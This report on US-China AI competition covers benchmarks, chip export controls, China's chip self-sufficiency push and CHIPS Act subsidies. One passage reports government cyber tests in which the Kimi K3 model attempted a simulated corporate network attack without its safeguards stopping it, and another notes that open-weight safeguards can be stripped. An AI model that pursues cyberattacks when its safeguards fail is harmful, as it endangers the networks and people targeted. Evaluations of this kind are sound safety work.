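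The test results were more mixed than these reactions. K3 ranked first among models at building the visible parts of websites, with 1,679 points against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in the FrontierMath mathematics test, a result that The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* describes as far behind. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged the model at least four months behind overall and probably six. He added that AI now progresses more each month than it used to, so a lead that is shorter in months may not be smaller in ability.

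K3 did worst on the abilities that matter most to the safety argument. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the model's release, reported tests by the British and American governments. K3 never took full control using any of 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, while the best American models did so with 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

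These results partly answer the objection that "a lead" is too vague to guide policy. A government can measure the gap in particular dangerous abilities, such as hacking or AI research, and base its decisions on that, even though there is no single lead. It would still have to watch many developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones that take turns in front, so a measurement of DeepSeek in spring is a poor guide to Moonshot in summer. Estimates of the gap were still changing in late November, when Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

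### How a lead leaks away

Distillation is a way to copy a model's abilities without seeing its inner workings. A developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This costs much less than discovering the same abilities through research. American companies do not offer their models in China, so Chinese developers that want to do this need accounts that hide who they are. The Decoder reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

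The accusation comes from a competitor, and the number of exchanges does not show how much the Chinese models gained from them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as an explanation for K3's weakness at cyberattacks. This is plausible, because the public versions of American models have safeguards against such work and so provide few examples to copy. But a company that simply concentrated on popular tasks such as website design would get the same uneven results. Mowshowitz called K3 "somewhat distilled", which is probably as much as the evidence supports. The share of China's speed that comes from copying, which strongly affected the arithmetic of a slowdown, therefore remains unknown.

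A lead can also disappear through theft. *Situational Awareness* distinguishes between stealing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, and stealing the ideas behind it. A thief who took the weights would wipe out the lead in that model at once, but would still need chips to run it. Ideas are even easier to move. Aschenbrenner thought that somebody could explain the main algorithmic secrets in a one-hour call, and that Chinese engineers already had the practical skill to use them.

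Developers sometimes publish their models for anyone to use. Aschenbrenner observed that a Chinese model called Yi-34B had almost the same design as Llama 2, which the American company Meta had published. Two years later the most capable open-weight models were Chinese, and Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights within two weeks of its launch. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, as Anthropic points out. Protection against terrorists or criminals therefore depends on the lead over the best open-weight model, and a lead over the Chinese government would not help much if Chinese companies published a model nearly as good.

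### Whether anyone would spend the lead

The argument fails if the leader never slows down, and some of its own premises make that likely. *Situational Awareness* holds that a lead of a few months could bring a decisive military advantage, and a government that believes this will be reluctant to give up even one of those months. Slowing down looks too dangerous when the rival is close, but a larger lead may not remove the reluctance, because the leader's own companies would still want to beat each other. After K3's release, Axios reported that the Trump administration faced a dilemma because stricter safety rules could slow American developers just as China was accelerating.

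Anthropic's paper recommends tighter chip limits, action against distillation and promoting American AI abroad, but it does not say how large a lead would be enough or what developers should do once they have it. With a target lead of 12 to 24 months and a current lead of several months, a government could follow this advice for years and still conclude that it was too early to slow down.

Amodei's answer is a law that binds every American developer. Companies would then no longer fear that a domestic competitor will take advantage of their caution, and would have only China to worry about. This answer is coherent, but it needs a legislature that will both restrict chip sales and regulate its own industry, and Amodei himself wrote that American policymakers had largely rejected both proposals. Fudenberg and Koh's model is more hopeful, because the leader pauses out of self-interest when the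 danger is great enough, though only if it recognises the danger. The proposals of autumn 2026 tested the willingness to slow down in practice.

### Whether seeking a lead provokes the rival

Pursuing a lead may also create the race it is meant to win. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. They warn that the United States might lose a race, that a race might lead to war, and that humanity might lose control of the technology whichever country was ahead. War becomes more likely partly because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count aircraft or missiles. Each side may overestimate its own strength, or fear that the other is about to gain a permanent advantage.

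*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) starts from two beliefs held by supporters of a race, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. It argues that a race is self-defeating on these assumptions. If China's government puts survival first and expects the loser to be at the winner's mercy, it has every reason to speed up or to sabotage the leader. Aschenbrenner accepted part of this, warning that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous". He proposed offering China a share of the benefits once it was clear that the United States would win. That offer would come after the most dangerous period, and China would have to trust a country that had just gained the power to break its promise.

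Supporters of a lead reply that China would compete anyway. Anthropic notes that Beijing launched its main programmes for chip independence years before the United States restricted sales. This is good evidence that China would have sought domestic capacity without provocation, but wanting secure supplies is different from racing to superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues cite, from the think tank's case against a pause, an announcement by the chief executive of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, of a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. That would be better evidence of a race, but a company's ambitions are not necessarily its government's. China's intentions are therefore uncertain, which leaves the United States in a security dilemma. Restraint would shorten its lead without any benefit if Beijing is already racing, while a sprint may persuade Beijing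 to start if it is not.

### Jeffrey Ding's critique

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes the importance of the lead. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a response to the May 2026 paper in his newsletter ChinAI, he lists seven assumptions that he considers unfounded. The most important concerns how quickly a new technology spreads. Anthropic claims that an army could field a new AI capability in "weeks, not years". Ding's research on more than ten general-purpose technologies found that they took far longer to change economies and armies. Electricity transformed armed forces over decades, mainly through communication, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons.

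If AI spreads in the same way, the country that uses it widely will gain more than the country that has the best model for a few months. Ding thinks China is weak at adopting technology widely. For example, it has strong cloud computing companies, but its businesses use cloud services at half the American rate. He also expects the drawbacks of chip limits to grow over time, because China would have time to build its own supply chain and escape future restrictions.

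Anthropic treats adoption as a separate front in the competition and warns that China could make up for weaker models by using them faster, but it ranks the quality of models first. Which side is right depends mostly on how fast AI improves. A reader who praised Ding's book commented beneath the newsletter that Ding had not taken seriously the prospect of massive improvement within a short time, including AI that improves itself. Ding does consider the possibility. He cites an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers had AI write all the code for a product, and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up after it. He argues that larger organisations would need much longer to adapt. That is a reasonable point about offices and armies, but it applies less to hacking or AI research, where a developer can use a new model without reorganising anyone else.

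Ding also doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer, but his evidence for this is weaker. He quotes Armstrong and colleagues as saying that extra competitors can sometimes reduce the danger. That passage is about the number of teams when each knows only its own capability, not the gap between the top two. In their model, a wider gap makes the leader more careful. Ding's better point is that harsher chip controls could undermine the cooperation on safety that Anthropic says it wants. In the model's terms, the controls might increase enmity as well as the lead.

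If he is right that adoption is slow and that a few months' advantage in models therefore brings little power, the United States would lose little by slowing down, even with a short lead. Neither side draws this conclusion. The people who most want a long lead tend to think that every month of it matters a great deal, so they have the most reason not to give up any of it by slowing down.

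## Limits on chip sales to China and China's effort to supply itself

The United States protects its lead in AI mainly by limiting what China can buy. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. China has responded by strengthening its effort to build its own chip industry, using public money, cheap electricity and political pressure. The controls have left China with far less compute than the United States, but Chinese companies still build competitive models. Chinese chip makers have also gained customers who would otherwise have bought American chips.

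### What the United States has restricted

In 2022, the Biden administration began requiring a licence to sell certain advanced chips to China, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides who gets a licence. For most advanced chips it applies a presumption of denial, meaning it refuses unless the applicant gives a strong reason. The rules also cover chip-making machines, because China might otherwise use them to make the chips it could not buy.

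The first rules applied only to chips that were fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, slowed the connections on its best chip, the H100, and sold the slower version in China as the H800. BIS tightened the rules in October 2023 to close loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

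The new test relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, far above the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of about 2,400. The H20 is poor at training models, but its fast memory makes it useful for inference (running a trained model).

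Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence for sales to any company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever it operates, to stop Chinese companies from getting around the limits on shipments to China by taking delivery elsewhere. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* explains that BIS restated this requirement in May 2026 because it had stopped enforcing parts of a different rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The Biden administration had meant that rule to sort the whole world into tiers of access to American chips.

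### Selling some chips again

The Trump administration has changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. It halted AI chip exports to China in April 2025 and allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied President Trump in person, arguing that it was better for China to depend on American chips than to go without them. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), an essay critical of the controls, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack".

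In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Its TPP is more than six times that of the H20. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS would judge applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000, which covered the H200 but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Exporters had to show that Chinese orders would not delay American ones or take up factory capacity that American customers needed. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what American customers had received. An independent American laboratory also had to test samples from each shipment.

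Sales never came close to that scale. Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026) reported that Nvidia had begun deliveries by mid-July 2026, but only in very limited numbers. *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, although Washington had approved up to 100,000 for each.

*Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and stopped shipping them. Nvidia did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent (*Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, The Express Tribune, 2026). Its forecast for the next quarter includes no data-centre sales in China. That is weak evidence of a lasting exit, because in August Nvidia had made the same forecast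 for the quarter in which it sold the $2.4 billion of chips (*Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, Stan, 2026).

Political opinion in Washington had turned against the sales by then. Huang resigned in November, partly because of his relationship with the head of a company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips into China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The board reinstated him 11 days later. According to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026), members of both parties were already questioning whether the Commerce Department had enforced the controls, and Nvidia promised stricter checks on who uses its chips through cloud companies.

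### The rules in December 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent American chips in foreign data centres without importing any. BIS closed much of this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November. In its announcement, BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which suggests that the Commerce Department had lost some control over the policy. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the changes. Together with the older rules, they leave these main controls in force:

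- Exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to China or to Chinese companies abroad. BIS still presumes denial, apart from the case-by-case route for H200-class chips shipped from the United States.
- Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will use the chips to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power.
- Exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will divert them. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt.

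Twelve million TPP equals about 760 H200s, at one data centre or across a linked group, which is enough for ordinary business computing but not for training a frontier model. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The H200 route still seems to be legally available, since Morrison Foerster does not list its repeal among the changes, but AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's halt has put the arrangement in doubt.

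### What Chinese sales are worth to America

Huang told an interviewer in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Chip companies often add that foreign sales pay for the research that keeps America ahead. Nvidia's accounts currently give this argument little support. In the quarter to October, Nvidia could have lost every Chinese sale without cutting its research budget. China accounted for $2.4 billion, or about 2%, of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue. Nvidia spent $9.2 billion on all its operating expenses, including research, and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders.

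The argument was stronger before the AI boom outside China grew so large. Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China in the financial year to January 2025, or 13% of its revenue. The H20 ban in April 2025 left it with a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use. Companies that sell chip-making machines depend more heavily on China. Lam Research, one of the largest, earned about two-fifths of its revenue there in its 2024 financial year.

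In August 2025, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from the chips it had just allowed them to sell to China. For Nvidia's H200, the share rose to 25%, and Trump called it a tariff. Nvidia had to route the chips through the United States so that the government could collect the money. The government may have required this because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

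A 25% charge on $2.4 billion would be $600 million. That is too little to matter to the federal budget, but it gives the government a financial interest in sales that it restricts on security grounds. The payment also doesn't make the chips any less useful to China.

The industry's position on the controls has changed with its commercial interests. Phenomenal World notes that no large technology company proposed giving China access to leading American chips when the administration asked for advice on AI strategy in March 2025. By September, executives were warning against missing the chance to spread American technology around the world. Former officials from Trump's first term called the H20 decision "a strategic misstep".

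### China's response

China wanted its own chips long before 2022. Its national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47.5 billion) in May 2024. Most of the money came from the finance ministry, state banks and state-owned companies. The second round was 47% larger than the first, and the third 69% larger than the second. The bigger increase in 2024 could reflect a response to the American controls, but the fund was already growing quickly. Washington had also restricted sales to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, in May 2019, so that year's round is not a clean baseline. In January 2025 state investors added a separate AI fund of 60 billion yuan.

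Beijing has also pressed companies to buy Chinese chips. Phenomenal World reports that Lutnick's remark about addiction angered officials, partly because it recalled the opium that Britain forced China to import in the nineteenth century. Officials told developers not to buy the H20, and the internet regulator later banned purchases of Nvidia chips. In November 2025 the government told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. The ban on Nvidia purchases did not last for everyone, and ByteDance and Tencent took delivery of H200s the following summer. Beijing may have wanted to reserve state-funded demand for Chinese suppliers while letting its best AI developers buy what they needed.

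Cheap electricity makes up for some of the weakness of domestic chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. These chips needed 30% to 50% more electricity than the H20 for the same work. A data centre that switched to them and used 40% more power at half the price would pay 70% of its old bill. The subsidy can more than cancel the extra running cost, although the public still pays for the extra electricity.

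The AI+ programme, which the State Council (China's cabinet) launched in August 2025, is meant to create demand by promoting AI in industry, science, public services and consumer products. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 puts more weight on supply. In its proposals for the plan, the Communist Party called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. The 2 trillion yuan data-centre network supports this effort because at least 80% of its technology is to be Chinese.

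China also controls supplies that America needs, and in October 2025 it announced sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. By then the US Defense Department was supporting a domestic buffer through a large stake in a Californian mine and a ten-year agreement to buy its output. Trump discussed American chips with President Xi Jinping when they met later that month, and the H200 decision followed in December. This timing doesn't prove that China traded minerals for chips, but a country imposing export controls also has to consider what its rival can withhold.

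### What self-supply costs inside China

Some of the money has gone to waste. Wuhan Hongxin, a chip maker that planned a 128 billion yuan factory, ran out of money before producing any chips, and a district government took it over in 2020. Phenomenal World reports that many new data centres are underused, so their owners must either rent out computing power for little profit or leave costly processors idle. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that up to 80% of new computing capacity was unused.

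Chinese AI companies can be short of compute, as they complain, even while data centres in China sit idle, because much of the idle capacity is in the wrong place or of the wrong kind. A developer training a frontier model needs thousands of fast chips working together, which a small centre with older chips in a remote province cannot provide. Local officials and investors built many such centres during the rush that followed ChatGPT, often with no particular customer in mind.

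Local governments carry part of the risk. ChinaTechNews' *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents and found over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) in projects designed around Nvidia chips that the United States restricts. The total includes buildings and planned investments, so the chips account for only part of it. Local governments backed some of these projects, and if the chips do not arrive, local taxpayers may be left with buildings that are only partly useful. Local governments were already short of money. At the end of 2023 they owed 14.3 trillion yuan in debts outside their official budgets, mostly from older infrastructure projects, and in 2024 Beijing approved a 10 trillion yuan refinancing programme.

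Officials also fear a price war in AI. China's electric-car industry expanded so fast that manufacturers cut prices until few could make money, a pattern that Chinese commentators call "involution". Xi has tried to slow AI investment for this reason, according to Phenomenal World. Low prices would help businesses that use AI, and therefore the AI+ programme, but would leave Chinese developers with less to spend on research.

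### DeepSeek and the argument over what it proved

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1, a model that worked through problems step by step and matched the best comparable American model on several tests. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, a model it had released the month before. The company reported that training V3 took about two months on 2,048 H800 chips and cost $5.6 million, assuming a price of $2 per chip per hour. The figure left out salaries and earlier experiments, but many people took it for the full cost of developing a frontier model. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors worried that developers would need fewer chips.

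Critics of the chip controls took R1 as proof that the controls had failed. Phenomenal World calls the episode a catch-22 because either the ban had worked and China could innovate without American chips, or DeepSeek had obtained banned chips and the ban had not worked. Supporters saw R1 as a reason to keep the controls and enforce them better. The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that DeepSeek had got restricted chips through intermediaries in Singapore. Amodei argued that month that training costs were falling steadily anyway, and that DeepSeek's talent made limiting its chips more important.

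The catch-22 overlooks the possibility that the first rules were badly designed. H800s were legal when Nvidia sold them, before BIS changed its test in October 2023, so DeepSeek's reported training run is mainly evidence of that bad design. It gives little guidance about the tighter rules that followed, since chips from before the change stay useful for years. The critics also treat a failure to stop China as a failure to slow it. A company that trained a good model on 2,048 chips might have trained a better one on 20,000. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

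DeepSeek did make its V3 model efficient. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned, but it uses only about 37 billion for each word or word fragment it processes. DeepSeek also did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which take less computing and memory than 16-bit ones. The shortage of chips gave DeepSeek a good reason to develop such methods, although American companies also save money by using less compute.

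An efficiency gain narrows the gap in compute only until the leading country adopts it too. Suppose American developers have ten times as much compute as Chinese ones. A method that makes Chinese compute three times as productive cuts the effective gap to about 3.3 times, but once the Americans adopt the method, the gap returns to ten times. DeepSeek published its main techniques, so American developers could adopt them quickly. Anthropic adds that finding better methods also takes compute, because researchers have to run experiments. This favours the country with more chips, though R1 shows that important discoveries are possible with a small stock of chips.

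### Whether the controls slowed China or spurred it

The size of the American advantage in compute depends on what one counts. The table gives the American figure for every 1 in China.

| What is compared | United States to China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical capacity of data centres, 2026 | 2.3 to 1 | Everlyn and colleagues |
| Capital spending on AI infrastructure, 2026 (forecast) | 5.8 to 1 | Rhodium Group |
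| Compute available for AI, if the US tightens its controls | about 11 to 1 | Study cited by Anthropic |
| Compute produced by Nvidia and by Huawei, 2026 | 25 to 1 | Analysis cited by Anthropic |
| Compute produced by Nvidia and by Huawei, 2027 | 50 to 1 | Analysis cited by Anthropic |

The gap is smallest in electricity and largest in chips, which suggests that China's main shortage is of good processors rather than places to put them. In the analysis comparing Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, Huawei's output is 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei could still be making more chips, since the ratio would fall by the same amount if its output grew by half while Nvidia's tripled.

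These percentages are a poor measure of the gap between the two countries. Nvidia sells chips worldwide, and China has other chip makers besides Huawei. On the other hand, the comparison leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

China also gets chips through smuggling. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 GW of power have ended up in China. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts for each chip, including its share of cooling and networking, that would be about a million chips. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales would amount to fewer than 100,000 chips at $25,000 to $30,000 each. Smuggling on this scale means that the controls have leaked badly and that Chinese buyers were willing to break American law and pay middlemen for chips they could not replace at home.

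According to Anthropic, executives at leading Chinese AI companies name compute as a main constraint and blame export controls for the shortage. One called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Such executives may exaggerate, either to excuse weaker models or to persuade Beijing to allow more imports. Anthropic observes that Chinese claims that the controls are futile come mainly from officials and state media, who have their own reason to want the controls lifted. Chinese purchases are better evidence than either side's public statements, and the smuggling and the Nvidia-based projects that Reuters found both support the executives' account.

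China's chip output is growing nonetheless. In 2025 Huawei began selling CloudMatrix, a system that links 384 of its own chips. SemiAnalysis calculated that it had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's leading 72-chip system but used 3.9 times as much electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so it can accept the higher power use as long as its factories can make enough chips. That is difficult because the American and Dutch governments have kept China from buying extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, and it cannot yet make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

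The limits on chipmaking machines mean Huawei can make only fewer and weaker chips, but the limits on chip sales remove Nvidia as a competitor, so Huawei can sell whatever it makes. Chinese chip makers therefore have more customers than they can supply. If the controls on machines had been as loose as those on chips were in 2022, the protected market would probably have helped Huawei much more.

This is also a problem for Lutnick's hope of keeping China dependent. American sales hold Huawei back only if they take customers from it. As long as Huawei can sell everything it makes, an extra H200 mostly adds to China's total compute. The executive whom Anthropic quotes likewise dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency. Huang's argument is stronger in the long run, because Chinese programmers who use Nvidia's software are harder for Huawei to win over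 later, and chip makers invest less if they expect American products to return. But this requires China to trust that the supply will continue. Washington changed its policy in April, July and December of 2025, and Nvidia stopped shipping in November 2026. A Chinese company that relied on American chips during that time would have good reason to want a domestic supplier, even a worse one.

On the evidence so far, the controls have slowed China's model developers by denying them compute and have helped its chip makers by giving them a protected market. It is much less certain that the controls caused China's drive for self-sufficiency, which began years earlier and might have reached a similar scale without them. The effect on models came first, but the help to chip makers could matter more if Chinese factories overcome the shortage of machines and memory, and the United States would then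 have less to withhold.

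## Public money for chip factories and the risk taxpayers carry

The United States can keep advanced chips from China, but it makes few of them itself. Nvidia, AMD and Apple design their chips in America and pay TSMC to manufacture them, mostly in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. A blockade or a war could cut off the supply. Since 2022 the federal government has committed tens of billions of dollars to domestic chip factories as a buffer against such a disruption. AI companies have used similar arguments to seek public support for their own projects, which raises the question of who would pay if those projects failed.

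### Dependence on Taiwan

In 2019 Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips, which do a computer's calculations, and South Korea had the rest. These figures come from a study by Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association. The United States' share of world capacity for all kinds of chips fell from around 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

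American officials had better evidence about China's military preparations than about its intentions. William Burns, then CIA director, said in February 2023 that President Xi had told his army to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, but that this did not mean he had decided to invade. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war would cost the world about $10 trillion and reduce American output by 6.7% in the first year, compared with 3.3% for a blockade. Much of the damage would come from lost trade with China and turmoil in financial markets, which chip factories could not prevent.

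Congress had other reasons to act. The Congressional Research Service lists competition with China, the supply of chips for weapons, and the shortages during the COVID-19 pandemic, which mostly affected older chips for products such as cars. But about 59% of the award money went to factories for leading-edge logic chips, and only 10% to factories for current-generation and older chips. That split fits the fear of losing Taiwan much better than it fits concern about the pandemic shortages.

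### Grants, tax credits and tariffs

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 set aside $39 billion for chip factories. A company that wins a grant spends its own money first, and the government reimburses it as the project reaches agreed milestones. By January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded up to $30.7 billion to 19 companies for 40 projects, plus $5.5 billion in loans. Another 12 companies had preliminary agreements, but public records showed no final awards for them as of June 2026.

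The Act also created a tax credit, which may cost more than the grants. It originally refunded 25% of what a company spent on a fab, and Congress raised this to 35% in 2025. In 2022 the Congressional Budget Office expected the Act's tax provisions to cost about $24 billion. TSMC alone now plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona, and if half of that qualified at the higher rate, the credit would come to about $46 billion. Projects must begin construction before 31 December 2026 to qualify. The deadline may help explain why TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December, although the company also has plenty of orders to fill.

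President Trump told Congress in March 2025 to "get rid of" the Act, arguing that tariffs were a better way to make companies build in America. His administration kept the Act and also used tariffs. In January 2026 it agreed to cut tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15%, Electronics360 reported. In return, Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in the United States, with another $250 billion to bring over other parts of the chip supply chain, according to NIST (2026), the Commerce Department agency that runs the grant programme. The administration also put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips but exempted those imported to build up the American technology supply chain. Unlike grants, tariffs raise money for the Treasury, but American buyers may pay higher prices. The exemption spares many of those buyers but also weakens the pressure on chip companies to move.

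Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted better terms from the companies that had won grants. He told senators in June 2025 that a grant of "4% or less" of a project's value seemed more appropriate. TSMC and Micron, an American memory-chip maker, got below this level by announcing larger investments while keeping all their grant money. Micron received another $275 million.

### The government's stake in Intel

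Intel is the only American company that makes leading-edge logic chips, and by 2025 it was in financial trouble. That August, the government agreed to release $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won, in exchange for about 10% of the company. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes court papers that WIRED obtained from a shareholder lawsuit. According to the papers, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Minutes of a board meeting described the proposed terms as unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later. The shareholder alleges that they gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and secured better terms, including immediate release of the money. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

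So far the deal has made taxpayers a large profit on paper. The government's 433.3 million shares cost it the equivalent of about $20.50 each. Phillips (2026) calculated in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* that they were worth about $61 billion at their peak in June 2026 and $24 billion in early November. If the government had just paid the grants, it would have received no shares.

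Whether the deal improved the buffer is less clear. The agreement released Intel from the milestones attached to $5.7 billion of the money, so the government gave up a way to make sure Intel built the factories. But it gained a way to discourage Intel from selling them. If Intel's share of its own manufacturing business falls below 51%, the government may buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share. At November's price of roughly $55, the purchase would be very expensive for the other shareholders.

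### The state of the factories

TSMC's first Arizona plant is mass-producing chips and adding to the company's profits, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the plant is producing more than 100 million chips for Apple this year. At the December ceremony, Trump put TSMC's investment at $365 billion, but the company said it was still $265 billion. The table also draws on Wu and Liu's *Where the CHIPS Fall*, a study of the Phoenix area for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. A lower nanometre (nm) figure means a more advanced chip.

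| Plant | Progress | Volume production | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | Making 4 nm-class chips | Since late 2024 | GeekRadar |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | Equipment due to arrive from the fourth quarter of 2026 | Second half of 2027 (3 nm) | GeekRadar; Chen |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | Equipment due to arrive from September 2027 | By 2030 (2 nm and below) | GeekRadar; Chen |
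| TSMC Arizona, fifth fab | Construction began in December 2026 | No date announced | GeekRadar |
| Intel Arizona, Fab 52 | Making chips | Since late 2025 | Wu and Liu |
| Micron New York, first fab | Opening delayed from 2028 | Opening due in the third quarter of 2030 | Congressional Research Service |

Several projects have run late, partly because of the grant programme itself. The Commerce Department did not announce its first final award until September 2024, more than two years after the Act passed. TSMC cited uncertainty about the money when it delayed its second fab. It had already delayed its first because it could not find enough workers able to install the equipment. Local unions objected when it tried to bring in workers from Taiwan.

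These dates matter because the factories provide no buffer until they produce chips. If the danger peaks around 2027, as many people inferred from Xi's order to his army, most of the planned capacity will arrive too late.

### What the money bought

Wu and Liu estimate that the chip investments had added about 26,500 jobs in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, by 2025. They compared the county with a weighted mix of similar counties that had no large chip projects. The federal grants came to about $550,000 per job, or close to $1 million with the tax credits. Earlier studies of government stimulus spending found costs of $22,000 to $125,000 per job.

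Most of the identified jobs were in construction, wholesale trade and technical services. Employment in chip manufacturing did not measurably change, because Intel was cutting staff while TSMC was hiring. Chip factories also employ few people relative to their cost. TSMC expects 6,000 permanent jobs at its first three fabs, which cost $65 billion, so its $6.6 billion grant comes to $1.1 million per job. The cost per job in the county should fall as more plants open, since the study covers less than a quarter of the planned investment.

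The national figures are similar. *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2026) estimates that the Act created 15,000 to 16,000 jobs in the chip industry and another 15,000 to 30,000 in related industries. If the government pays out all $30.7 billion of its awards, each job will have cost about $670,000 to $1 million, not counting tax credits.

This is a poor return for a jobs programme, and politicians promoted the Act partly as a source of well-paid factory work. But it is a weak measure of the Act's value as insurance, since a factory with few workers is just as useful in a blockade as one with many. A better measure is how many advanced chips the country can now make.

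In 2024 Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, set a goal of making about 20% of the world's leading-edge logic chips in the United States by 2030. Her successor, Howard Lutnick, states his goal as a share of domestic demand. He said on 6 December 2026 that American factories would supply half of the chips the country uses, up from less than 2% when Trump took office, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Says U.S. Chip Output Will Cover Half of Domestic Demand*.

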